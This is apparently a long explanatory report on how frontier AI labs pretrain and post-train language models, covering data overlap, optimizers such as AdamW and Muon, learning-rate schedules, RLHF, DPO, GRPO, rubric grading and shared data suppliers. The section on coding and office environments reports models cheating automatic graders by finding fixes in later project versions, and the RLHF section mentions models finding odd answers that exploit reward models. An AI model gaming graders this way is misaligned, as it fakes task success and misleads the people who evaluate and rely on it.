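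OLMo 3 keeps the two kinds of text in separate stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage of 5.9 trillion tokens of natural text, including academic PDFs converted to plain text. A mid-training stage of 100 billion tokens adds mathematics and code problems, example instructions and written-out reasoning. A final 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents teach the model to handle longer inputs. Z.ai and DeepSeek also have a mid-training stage, in which both train on records of models working as agents.

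### How much the corpora overlap

The Allen Institute has released the exact tokens used in every stage of OLMo 3's training, as well as the 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text from which it drew the first stage's data, so anyone can check which documents the model learned from. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a total of more than 32 trillion tokens and names categories (mathematics, code, web pages, long documents) without their shares. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek adds one proportion, seven text-only tokens for each token of mixed text and images. OpenAI's lower bound of 10 trillion tokens for GPT-6 Astra is even less informative. *OLMo* (2024) reported that developers seldom released pretraining data even for open models, and this has changed little at the frontier.

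Some pretraining data certainly overlaps between projects. OLMoE's corpus combines DCLM's dataset with selected parts of Dolma, so two open projects trained on some of the same documents. OpenAI lists Common Crawl among its sources, and DeepSeek rebuilt its web crawl from Common Crawl after finding that the old one favoured pages with little besides text. Z.ai shares a filtering method with DCLM and takes code from the Software Heritage archive.

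None of this shows how many documents two closed labs have in common. If each lab kept a tenth of the same crawl, a tenth of one lab's pages would also be in the other's corpus if their choices were unrelated, and all of them would be if their filters were identical. The real overlap is probably somewhere in between, because most labs want correct, well-written, informative text and reject the same spam. Only the labs could measure the overlap, and they would have to show each other their data.

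### AdamW

For nearly a decade almost every lab used some form of Adam as its optimizer. The version called AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter θ, whose gradient at step t is gₜ:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η [ m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) + λ θₜ₋₁ ]

The first average, m, is the momentum. With DeepSeek's β₁ = 0.9, it mostly reflects the last ten or so steps, which smooths out differences between batches. The second, v, averages the squared gradient, and with β₂ = 0.95 it mostly reflects the last twenty or so steps. Both start at zero, which makes them too small at first. The hats mark values corrected for this, m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ).

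Dividing by √v̂ makes the step almost independent of the gradient's scale. A parameter whose gradient is always 0.001 and one whose gradient is always 10 both move by the learning rate η at every step. A parameter whose gradient keeps changing sign hardly moves, because its momentum averages out to nearly zero. The small constant ε, which DeepSeek sets to 10⁻²⁰, prevents division by zero.

The last term, λθ, is weight decay, which pulls every parameter toward zero and discourages needlessly large values. With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, it shrinks each parameter by 0.0027% per step. AdamW shrinks all parameters in the same proportion. Plain Adam instead adds λθ to the gradient, so the division by √v̂ weakens the decay for parameters with large gradients. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends never using plain Adam for language models.

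### Muon

AdamW treats each parameter separately, although most parameters are entries in matrices that act as a whole. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, updates whole matrices. For a weight matrix W with n rows, m columns and gradient G, DeepSeek's version is

Mₜ = μ Mₜ₋₁ + Gₜ

Wₜ = (1 − ηλ) Wₜ₋₁ − η γ √max(n, m) · orth(μ Mₜ + Gₜ)

The matrix M is again a momentum, with μ = 0.95. Any matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe a set of directions and Σ lists how strongly the matrix acts along each one. The operation orth replaces these strengths with 1 and returns UVᵀ. A direction that is weak in the gradients therefore gets as large an update as the dominant one.

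Computing U, Σ and V exactly would be slow on graphics chips, so Muon uses repeated matrix multiplication, a method known as Newton–Schulz iteration:

M ← aM + b(MMᵀ)M + c(MMᵀ)²M.

Each round leaves the directions unchanged and changes each strength σ to aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵. DeepSeek runs eight rounds with (a, b, c) = (3.4445, −4.7750, 2.0315). A strength of 0.01 grows to 0.03, 0.12, 0.40 and 1.09 in the first four rounds, then swings between about 0.7 and 1.1 in the other four. Two more rounds with (2, −1.5, 0.5) bring it to 1.01 and then 1.00.

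The entries of an orthogonalized matrix have a typical size of 1/√max(n, m). Multiplying by √max(n, m) raises this to 1, and multiplying by γ = 0.18 brings it close to the size of an ordinary AdamW update, so DeepSeek can reuse its AdamW learning rates for Muon.

Orthogonalization makes no sense for a list of separate numbers, so in V4 DeepSeek kept AdamW for the normalization scales, the token embeddings and the final prediction layer. In V4.1-Flash, it moved the embeddings and the prediction layer to a rule that evens out the typical size of each row and column of the update. It did this to save memory, because the model has an additional lookup table of 196 billion parameters and AdamW would need two running averages for each of them. The new rule, like Muon, needs only one.

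Moonshot's researchers found in 2025 that the Muon optimizer was about twice as computationally efficient as Adam in pretraining, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). *MuonAll* (2025) reports that they made it work at scale by adding weight decay and adjusting the size of the updates, and tested it on a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 16 billion parameters and 5.7 trillion training tokens. In a separate study, *Muon* (2025), models with latent attention and MoE layers needed 48 to 52% as much computation with Muon as with AdamW to reach the same loss.

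Muon's advantage over AdamW also appears when researchers tune both optimizers carefully. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), 60-million-parameter models had a loss 0.03 to 0.20 lower with Muon than with AdamW, which means they gave the correct next token 3 to 22% more probability on (geometric) average.

Saving computation doesn't always save time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) trained two small language models and two image models from matched starting weights. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons on equal data. But in wall-clock time, AdamW led on language because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time. This overhead matters less in a frontier run, since Muon orthogonalizes once per step regardless of batch size, and DeepSeek's batches contain up to 100 million tokens. When the study picked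 one configuration at random from a fixed pool for each optimizer, the average shortfall from the best result was 13.66% for Muon and 7.52% for AdamW, so Muon was more sensitive to the choice of settings in this test.

Muon can also change which architecture performs better. DeepSeek's V2 experiments, which predate Muon, favoured latent attention over grouped-query attention. Z.ai found the opposite when it trained with Muon, with latent attention scoring 48.9 and grouped-query attention 53.3 on BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning test. Z.ai then split the query, key and value matrices by attention head and orthogonalized each part separately, which raised latent attention's score to 51.8. Z.ai considers the gap closed, although grouped-query attention still scored higher on three of the four tests in its comparison.

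DeepSeek and Moonshot now also apply Muon to each attention head separately. They first took different approaches to a related problem, in which attention scores grow out of control during training. Moonshot limited the scores in Kimi K2 with a technique it calls QK-Clip, while DeepSeek V4 normalizes the queries and keys. Z.ai reports that splitting Muon by head kept the scores stable without clipping.

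### The learning rate over a run

The learning rate η changes during training. At the start, the parameters are random and AdamW's averages are based on only a few batches, so large steps could damage the model. Developers therefore raise η gradually from near zero, a phase called warmup. OLMo 3 and DeepSeek V4 both warm up for 2,000 steps.

Later in the run the rate has to fall, because large steps make the parameters jump around a good solution without settling into it. Under a cosine schedule the fall begins at once:

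η(p) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min)(1 + cos πp),

where p is the completed fraction of the decay. The rate drops slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. With a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a minimum of a tenth of that, it is 1.65 × 10⁻⁴ halfway through.

The cosine formula depends on the total length of the run, which is awkward if plans change. Ettinger and colleagues planned a cosine schedule over 5 trillion tokens for the smaller OLMo 3 model, then stretched the second half to cover all 5.93 trillion tokens of their data. They scheduled the larger model's run over the full data but stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens, when the learning rate was slightly above its target.

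A warmup-stable-decay schedule avoids this by holding the rate constant after warmup and lowering it only near the end. The lab can extend the constant phase indefinitely and start a short decay from any saved checkpoint. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) uses this schedule for all its models. Wang and colleagues also used it for the baselines they trained with a combination of Muon and AdamW. DeepSeek mixes the two schedules. For V4.1-Flash, it held the rate at 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ until 28 trillion tokens, lowered it along a cosine to 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ by 40 trillion, and kept it there for the last 5 trillion.

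Gradient clipping protects the run from unusual batches. If the length of the gradient vector exceeds a threshold, usually 1, clipping scales the whole vector down to that length. With a threshold of 1, a gradient of length 8 keeps its direction but has every entry divided by 8. Muon discards the overall size of its momentum matrix, but clipping still limits how much an unusual batch can contribute to the momentum.

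Large mixture-of-experts models still sometimes become unstable. DeepSeek saw sudden spikes in the loss while training V4 and traced them to extreme values in the MoE layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. DeepSeek then limited the values inside the feed-forward layers to between −10 and 10, citing OpenAI for the method. When a spike occurred, it also had the router temporarily use slightly older parameters than the rest of the network. DeepSeek writes that it does not fully understand why either remedy works.

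Low-precision arithmetic saves memory and time but adds rounding errors. Most training calculations use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers the same range as ordinary 32-bit numbers but with only two or three significant digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, so 256 + 1 gives 256. A long sum in this format could lose most of its small terms. DeepSeek therefore sends the gradients of its experts between chips in bfloat16 but adds them in 32 bits. When converting to 16 bits, it rounds up or down at random so that the errors tend to cancel out.

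### Choosing settings from small runs

No lab can afford to try many settings at full size. It trains many small models, fits a formula to the results and extrapolates. The usual formula, a scaling law, is

L(M, D) = L∞ + α_M M^(−γ_M) + α_D D^(−γ_D),

where M is the computation per token (roughly six operations for every active parameter), D is the number of training tokens, and L∞ is the loss that no amount of either would remove. The α and γ values come from the fit. Total computation is M × D, so on a fixed budget a larger model sees less text, and the lowest point of the curve shows the best compromise. DeepMind used this form in its Chinchilla paper of 2022 to revise OpenAI's earlier answer.

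The same method works for the optimizer's settings. For a design modelled on Qwen3.5, Wang and colleagues fitted a best learning rate of 421 M^(−0.408) D^(−0.152) and a best batch size of 36.8 M^(−0.047) D^(0.485) tokens, where M is the computation per token and D is the amount of text. By these formulas, doubling the computation per token lowers the best learning rate by about a quarter, and doubling the amount of text raises the best batch size by 40%.

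The formulas predict a batch of about 40 million tokens for DeepSeek V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used 75.5 million, so the prediction is within a factor of two, even though the run was about 25,000 times larger than the largest in the fit. Some of the agreement may be luck, since the runs differ in design, data and optimizer details.

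Another way to carry a setting from small models to large ones is to change how the network scales. In a standard transformer, the best learning rate shifts as the layers get wider. μP (maximal update parametrization) adjusts each layer's starting weights and learning rate according to its width, so that one training step changes the layer's output by about the same amount at any width. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) tested this on MoE models with Muon, starting from a vector length of 256 and 16 experts. It widened the model by factors of two, four and eight, and tried nine learning rates at each size. The same rate was best at every width with μP, but the best rate changed without it.

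Small models may score no better than chance on mathematics and code, so a better data mix makes no visible difference to their scores. The largest routine experiments by Ettinger and colleagues used 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. They therefore measured how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes, which improves long before the model starts to answer correctly. They developed their recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it directly to the 32-billion-parameter model.

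### The price of an error

A failed large run is expensive enough to discourage experiments. The larger OLMo 3 model, small by frontier standards, trained for 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which comes to about $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The well-known figure for the base model behind DeepSeek R1 is $5.576 million, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that this leaves out earlier research and test runs. A team that finds out in the sixth week that its learning rate was too high has lost most of the budget and, perhaps worse, six weeks on the cluster. Copying settings that worked in a long run at another lab is free and removes some of that risk.

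*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes how a small team that builds Portuguese models chose its optimizer. After reading encouraging accounts of Muon from larger developers, the team ran one comparison on about 25 billion tokens. The size of the gradient fluctuated much less from step to step with Muon than with AdamW alone (0.077 against 0.191 on the team's measure), and the team adopted Muon for the full run on that evidence.

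The reports with the most detail show which settings have become common and which haven't:

| Model | Tokens | Batch size in tokens | Peak learning rate | After warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 4 million | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | cosine, stretched midway |
| OLMo 3 32B | 5.5 trillion | 8 million | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | cosine, cut short |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 32 trillion | up to 75.5 million | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | flat, cosine near the end |
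| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 33 trillion | up to 94.4 million | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | flat, cosine near the end |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 45 trillion | 100.6 million | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | flat to 28 trillion, cosine to 40 trillion, then flat |

All five runs warmed up the learning rate over about 2,000 steps and were scheduled to end at a tenth of its peak. The peaks differed by a factor of three, the amount of text by a factor of eight and the batch size by a factor of 25. The labs also increased sequence length differently. OLMo 3 used sequences of 8,192 tokens until its last stage. DeepSeek V4 began with 4,000 tokens and went up to a million in stages, while V4.1-Flash began with 64,000.

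Weight decay is the most uniform setting. DeepSeek uses 0.1 for both AdamW and Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* uses 0.1 for every model, and so does *Curvature-Conditioned Multiscale Momentum with Sphere Constraints for LLM Pretraining* (2026), which also shares DeepSeek's Muon momentum of 0.95. This value may be close to the best one, or everyone may have inherited it and few people tested it, since both papers tuned the learning rate or schedule but kept weight decay fixed.

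### Results that go unreported

Training reports, like published designs, seldom mention abandoned ideas. If three labs report the same setting, a fourth may have tried it without success and not reported it, so their agreement is weak evidence that the alternatives are worse.

Some reports do mention failures. The OLMoE team added Reddit posts and a set of instruction examples to its data, found no consistent gain and said it didn't know why. Z.ai gives more detail on the attention designs it rejected for GLM-5. It took a finished model with 9 billion parameters, replaced half of its full-attention layers with layers that need less computation, and trained each version on another 190 billion tokens. On RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, the original model scored 75.3 at 128,000 tokens. A version that alternated full and sliding-window attention layers scored 44.9, and one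 with Gated DeltaNet layers scored 64.0. Z.ai chose DeepSeek's learned sparse attention instead.

However, Z.ai had converted an existing model, and a network built with linear layers from the start may lose much less. The company later used linear layers in GLM-5.3-Flash.

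## Post-training reports: from human ratings to automatically checked answers

OpenAI once described post-training in far more detail than it does today. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) explains how the company turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, using supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Labs still use both methods, but since 2025 much of the effort has gone into rewards computed by a program.

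### Learning from written examples

For supervised fine-tuning, about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, wrote example answers. The resulting training set had about 13,000 prompts. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on open-source training software, gives the loss for a prompt x and an example answer y as

L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

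where yᵢ is the answer's i-th token. This is essentially the pretraining loss, but the sum covers only the tokens of the answer, so the model learns to respond to prompts and not to write them.

Ouyang and colleagues found that the loss on unseen examples got worse after one pass through the data, while people's ratings of the model kept improving with further passes. They made 16 passes. Reproducing the contractors' wording was evidently a different goal from pleasing a reader, which the later steps train for directly.

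### Learning from comparisons

For RLHF, OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model, which learns from these pairs, is a language model whose last layer outputs a single score r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x. For a pair in which people preferred y₊ to y₋, the loss is

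L = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The value of σ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person prefers y₊. If y₊ scores one point more than y₋, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If y₋ scores one point more instead, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0.

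A reward model can't be much more consistent than the people it learns from. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models trained on the ratings of four fifths of the contractors predicted the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for those contractors and 69.6% of the time for the rest.

In the reinforcement learning itself, the lab maximizes the average of

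r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

over answers that the model writes itself. Here π(y | x) is the probability that the current model gives to its answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability under the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If an answer has become ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.12 points.

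The penalty exists because the reward model has only seen answers like those the starting model writes, so without it the language model could find strange answers that score highly by accident. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives preventing this as one of the penalty's two purposes. A better reward model is harder to exploit in this way, so *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) lowered the penalty weight β from 0.05 to 0.0325 when it used reward models with 70 billion parameters.

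OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this step. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected reward. If an answer does better than expected, PPO makes its tokens more likely, and if it does worse, less likely. PPO also limits each update by comparing a token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once the ratio leaves a narrow band, for instance 0.8 to 1.2, pushing it further does not improve the training objective. PPO requires running four large networks: the model in training, the frozen starting model, the reward model and the value model.

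Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But training on preferences lowered scores on some public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning.

### Two variants of preference training

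Direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers at Stanford published in 2023, does without the reward model. It starts from the fact that the penalized objective has an exact solution. The best possible model gives an answer the probability

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z(x). Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when the reward-model loss subtracts one score from the other. What remains is

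L = −log σ( β [ log π(y₊ | x)/π₀(y₊ | x) − log π(y₋ | x)/π₀(y₋ | x) ] ).

The language model thus serves as its own reward model. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 5. The implied difference in reward is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the loss is again 0.31. Training takes little more than a pass over a fixed set of pairs, which is why small groups can afford it. Raschka counts DPO among the ideas that became mainstream despite coming from academia. Its weakness is that the pairs don't change, so nobody judges the new kinds of answers the model begins to write.

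The other variant, which Anthropic published in 2022 as Constitutional AI, uses a model to judge answers. The model first criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and the lab fine-tunes it on the rewritten versions. A model then picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle, and these choices become the training data for the reward model. Anthropic first used this for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness. The later steps use the same mathematics as RLHF, but a short document now has much of the influence that thousands of individual judgments had.

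### Learning from checked answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the checking program gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO drops PPO's value model. It has the language model answer the same question several times and uses the group's average as the expected reward. In the formula that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives, the score of answer i is

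Aᵢ = ( Rᵢ − mean(R) ) / std(R),

where R is the list of rewards in the group.

Suppose the model answers a mathematics question eight times and two of the answers are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8) = √0.1875 = 0.433. Each correct answer scores 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. (Software that divides by 7 instead of 8 gets +1.62 and −0.54.) The update then makes every token of the two correct answers more likely and every token of the six wrong ones less likely, within PPO's limits. The original version also penalizes drift. Even a correct step in a wrong answer gets −0.58, but over many questions these errors should partly cancel out.

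If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so difficulty matters. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI. Several wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested retiring a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

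Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. Suppose a model answers two questions 64 times each, getting the first right half the time and the second right only once. With the division, the absolute scores add up to 64 for the first question and about 16 for the second. Without it, they add up to 32 and about 2. Researchers disagree about whether this extra weight helps. Raschka's list of changes to GRPO in 2025 includes both dropping the division and keeping it, along with removing the drift penalty or setting its strength separately for each subject. In his small experiments, some of these changes stopped bad updates from ruining a run. Two labs that both report using GRPO may therefore be running noticeably different algorithms.

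In DeepSeek's first test, on a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 82.9% to 88.2%, and on the harder MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, offers a theoretical reason for such gains. If rewards are either right or wrong and each round finds the best model for its objective, the chance of a correct answer converges to a fixed level above the starting model's, which depends on the initial success rate and the strength of the drift penalty. Real training only approximates those conditions.

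GRPO and RLVR are separate choices, although people often mention them together. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, describes GRPO with either a reward model or a checking program. It also notes that GRPO usually needs many more answers per prompt than PPO, since each answer's score depends entirely on the others in its group.

### Code, office work and rubrics

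A mathematics task needs only a question and a known answer, but most other work needs an environment, which consists of the actions a model can take (running code, clicking buttons, searching documents) and the software that responds to them. A task in the environment is a prompt with a grader. For a coding task, the environment may hold a software project with a known bug, and the grader runs the project's tests after the model finishes. For an office task, the environment may be a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the grader compares the model's table with a reference solution. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected the fastest growth in office work of this kind, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records.

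An automatic grader rewards any answer that passes, even if the model cheated. In coding tasks, models have looked up the fix in later versions of the project that the environment's builders had left accessible. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to such cheating as the most important quality of an environment. Tests can also be wrong. According to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry, OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and a check of 138 of its tasks found substantial problems in 59.4%. Training tasks with similar faults would penalize correct fixes or reward incorrect ones.

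No test can show whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so labs pay professionals to write rubrics. In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a writer using the pseudonym Katya describes joining several hundred people on a project for Mercor, a San Francisco company that sells training data. They made up questions that a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours. A language model can then grade new answers against the list. An answer that meets seven of ten criteria might earn 0.7, and GRPO can use that score just as it would a 0 or a 1.

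Rubrics bring back much of the judgment that RLVR had removed, because the reward again depends on what certain people consider good work and on how a second model interprets their criteria. Something similar happens when labs try to reward the reasoning as well as the result. DeepSeek reported in its R1 paper that scoring individual steps helped too little to justify the extra computation, but its later DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a second model to grade whole explanations.

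### What still differs between labs

The loss functions are public, so labs differ more in which behaviour they reward. While collecting training data for a 2022 project, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, even if the request might be harmful. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. If the training data had followed the second set of instructions, the same algorithm would have produced a different model. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general.

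Some labs now publish the behaviour they aim for. Anthropic's constitution, in the version of January 2026, mostly explains values and relies on the model's judgment, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source: the company's rules override an app developer's, which override the user's. The two documents would often lead to the same answer, since both describe a helpful assistant that refuses to help build weapons of mass destruction. They are more likely to diverge on unforeseen requests, where Anthropic's model has to weigh values and OpenAI's has to work out whose instruction ranks higher. A published specification states what the lab intends, but it doesn't show how the lab turned the text into rewards or how closely the model follows it.

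Labs also differ in how much they rely on each stage. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so its progress over 18 months came from post-training. Over the same period, Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a lot from larger pretraining runs. DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000, about 5% of the reported cost of V3 itself. Weaker labs may rely more on supervised fine-tuning. A founder told Barber and Denain that trailing labs often prefer to buy finished examples of solved tasks because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to get working.

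The tasks also differ, at least in part. Labs build some environments themselves, to avoid suppliers' margins and keep their priorities secret. They also work with software companies. Anthropic has a partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has partnerships with Shopify and Stripe for shopping. Barber and Denain think such partners probably help create training tasks, though the terms are private. But many environments imitate the same few products, such as Slack, Salesforce and Excel, and others are adapted from well-known benchmarks, so two labs could commission everything separately and still train on similar work.

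### Suppliers that serve rival labs

Labs can also become alike by buying from the same supplier, even if they don't copy each other or know that they share one. OpenAI was already using Scale AI in 2022, and by 2025 the data business was very large. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on environments to train AI agents* (2025) reported that Surge, a data company that had reportedly earned $1.2 billion the year before, worked with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and had set up a new group to build environments.

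Mercor has a similar list of customers, according to a July 2026 report by The Information that 茄子 (2026) summarizes in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor's main customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as the younger labs Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models.

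American suppliers sell to Chinese labs too. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, November 2026) summarizes the reporting. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, citing two entrepreneurs who said they heard the figure from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine suppliers to Chinese labs and saw data indicating that Mercor sold coding environments to Alibaba. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai and that these did much to improve Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

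Most of this comes from unnamed sources or leaked records, but some of it is on the record. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company has Chinese customers and said they account for less than 1% of revenue, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (December 2026), which cites Forbes. At Mercor's revenue pace in early 2026, that would be at most about $12 million a year, so if the Forbes estimate is right, other suppliers do nearly all of this trade. According to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, the company plans to open an office in Asia to win more customers, including Chinese model developers. China also has its own suppliers, such as UniPat, a data company less than a year old. 硅星人 describes reports that Alibaba would lead an investment of about $300 million in UniPat and that Tencent would join,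 which would give two competing labs stakes in the same supplier.

How similar this makes the models depends on what the labs buy. If a supplier sells the same environment to several labs, those labs train on the same tasks with the same graders. Barber and Denain found that suppliers do this, and two founders independently said that an exclusive contract costs four to five times as much as a shared one, which gives labs a strong reason to share. Forbes also described standardized datasets that suppliers can offer to several buyers. But much of the work is made to order. Katya's managers called the buyer only "the client", and a supplier that recruits lawyers for one lab's rubrics may recruit different lawyers, with different instructions, for another's. No one has published a count of the tasks that two labs have in common.

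A purchased environment can change a model. In a guide published in September 2026, Mercor described preparing 1,928 tasks for post-training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. After training, the model solved 27.3% of a separate set of 480 tasks on the first attempt, up from 16.1%. Mercor had an obvious interest in a good result, and the guide doesn't mention a purchase by Alibaba. Still, if several labs bought the same tasks, their models would probably all improve at the same things.

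The labs treat shared suppliers as a risk. Google was Scale AI's largest customer until Meta bought a large stake in Scale in 2025. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* (Buteau) cites a Reuters report that Google then planned to leave, as Meta's rivals worried that their plans would leak. Meta suspended its own work with Mercor after a security breach in 2026. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* lists "a differentiable frontier" among the American assets that such breaches endanger. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that the United States could use existing law to stop sales to Chinese labs. That would cut one connection between American and Chinese models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still share suppliers.

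### What the labs themselves disclose

In 2022 OpenAI published the size of each of its three training sets, the size of its reward model and how often its contractors agreed with one another. The system cards for its current models, like Anthropic's, are far less specific, so the public doesn't know how much computation the closed labs spend on each stage, how many tasks they use, or what share of the reward comes from programs, rubrics and people. Even the suppliers know only part of it. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers use the environments for reinforcement learning and how much they use them to generate fine-tuning examples.

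## Dated histories: copying or independent discovery

Two labs can end up with the same technique because one copied it from the other, or because both worked on the same problem with the same tools. If convergence depends on copying, labs should drift apart when they stop publishing, but if it comes from independent discovery, secrecy will do little to keep them different.

Papers, code and product announcements are dated, and copying and independent discovery should leave different patterns in them. A lab that copies should cite its source and publish after a delay long enough to test the idea and scale it up. It may also reproduce arbitrary details of the original. Editors of old manuscripts look for the same sign, because two scribes can spell a word correctly without any contact, but if they make the same odd mistake, one probably copied from the other or both from a common source. Labs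 that discover something independently should publish at about the same time, and their versions should differ in detail because each team made its own arbitrary choices.

### Multiple discoveries in science

Sociologists asked this question about science long before there were AI labs. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, gives examples such as Darwin and Wallace on natural selection and the nearly simultaneous telephone patents of Bell and Gray. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called these cases "multiples" and argued that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers work on the problem. He noted that people had repeatedly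 rediscovered this idea too, including Macaulay, Engels and Einstein.

Merton went further in 1961, arguing that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so those made only once need a special explanation (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Many of Henry Cavendish's results, for example, stayed unknown after his death, and other scientists rediscovered them.

Merton also noted that historians know who made a discovery but usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Nobody can therefore say how many competent people must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely.

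Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for multiples, counting papers as the same discovery if each independently displaced the same older reference in later citations. Their results support Merton's main argument but not the simple statistical model that goes with it. In that model, many researchers each have a small, independent chance of success, so the number of discoverers follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of one discoverer, 37% of possible discoveries have none, 37% have one, 18% have two and only 0.4% have five or more. Li and colleagues instead found a long tail, with some discoveries made many more times than the model predicts. Citations are an indirect measure, since two papers can replace the same reference without containing the same idea. But one would expect a long tail if researchers crowd onto a few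 problems, as AI labs do.

Merton's argument is difficult to apply to AI labs because their employees read the same papers and hear the same rumors. The same discovery by several groups counts as evidence of inevitability only if the groups had no contact.

### From a speed contest to a trillion parameters

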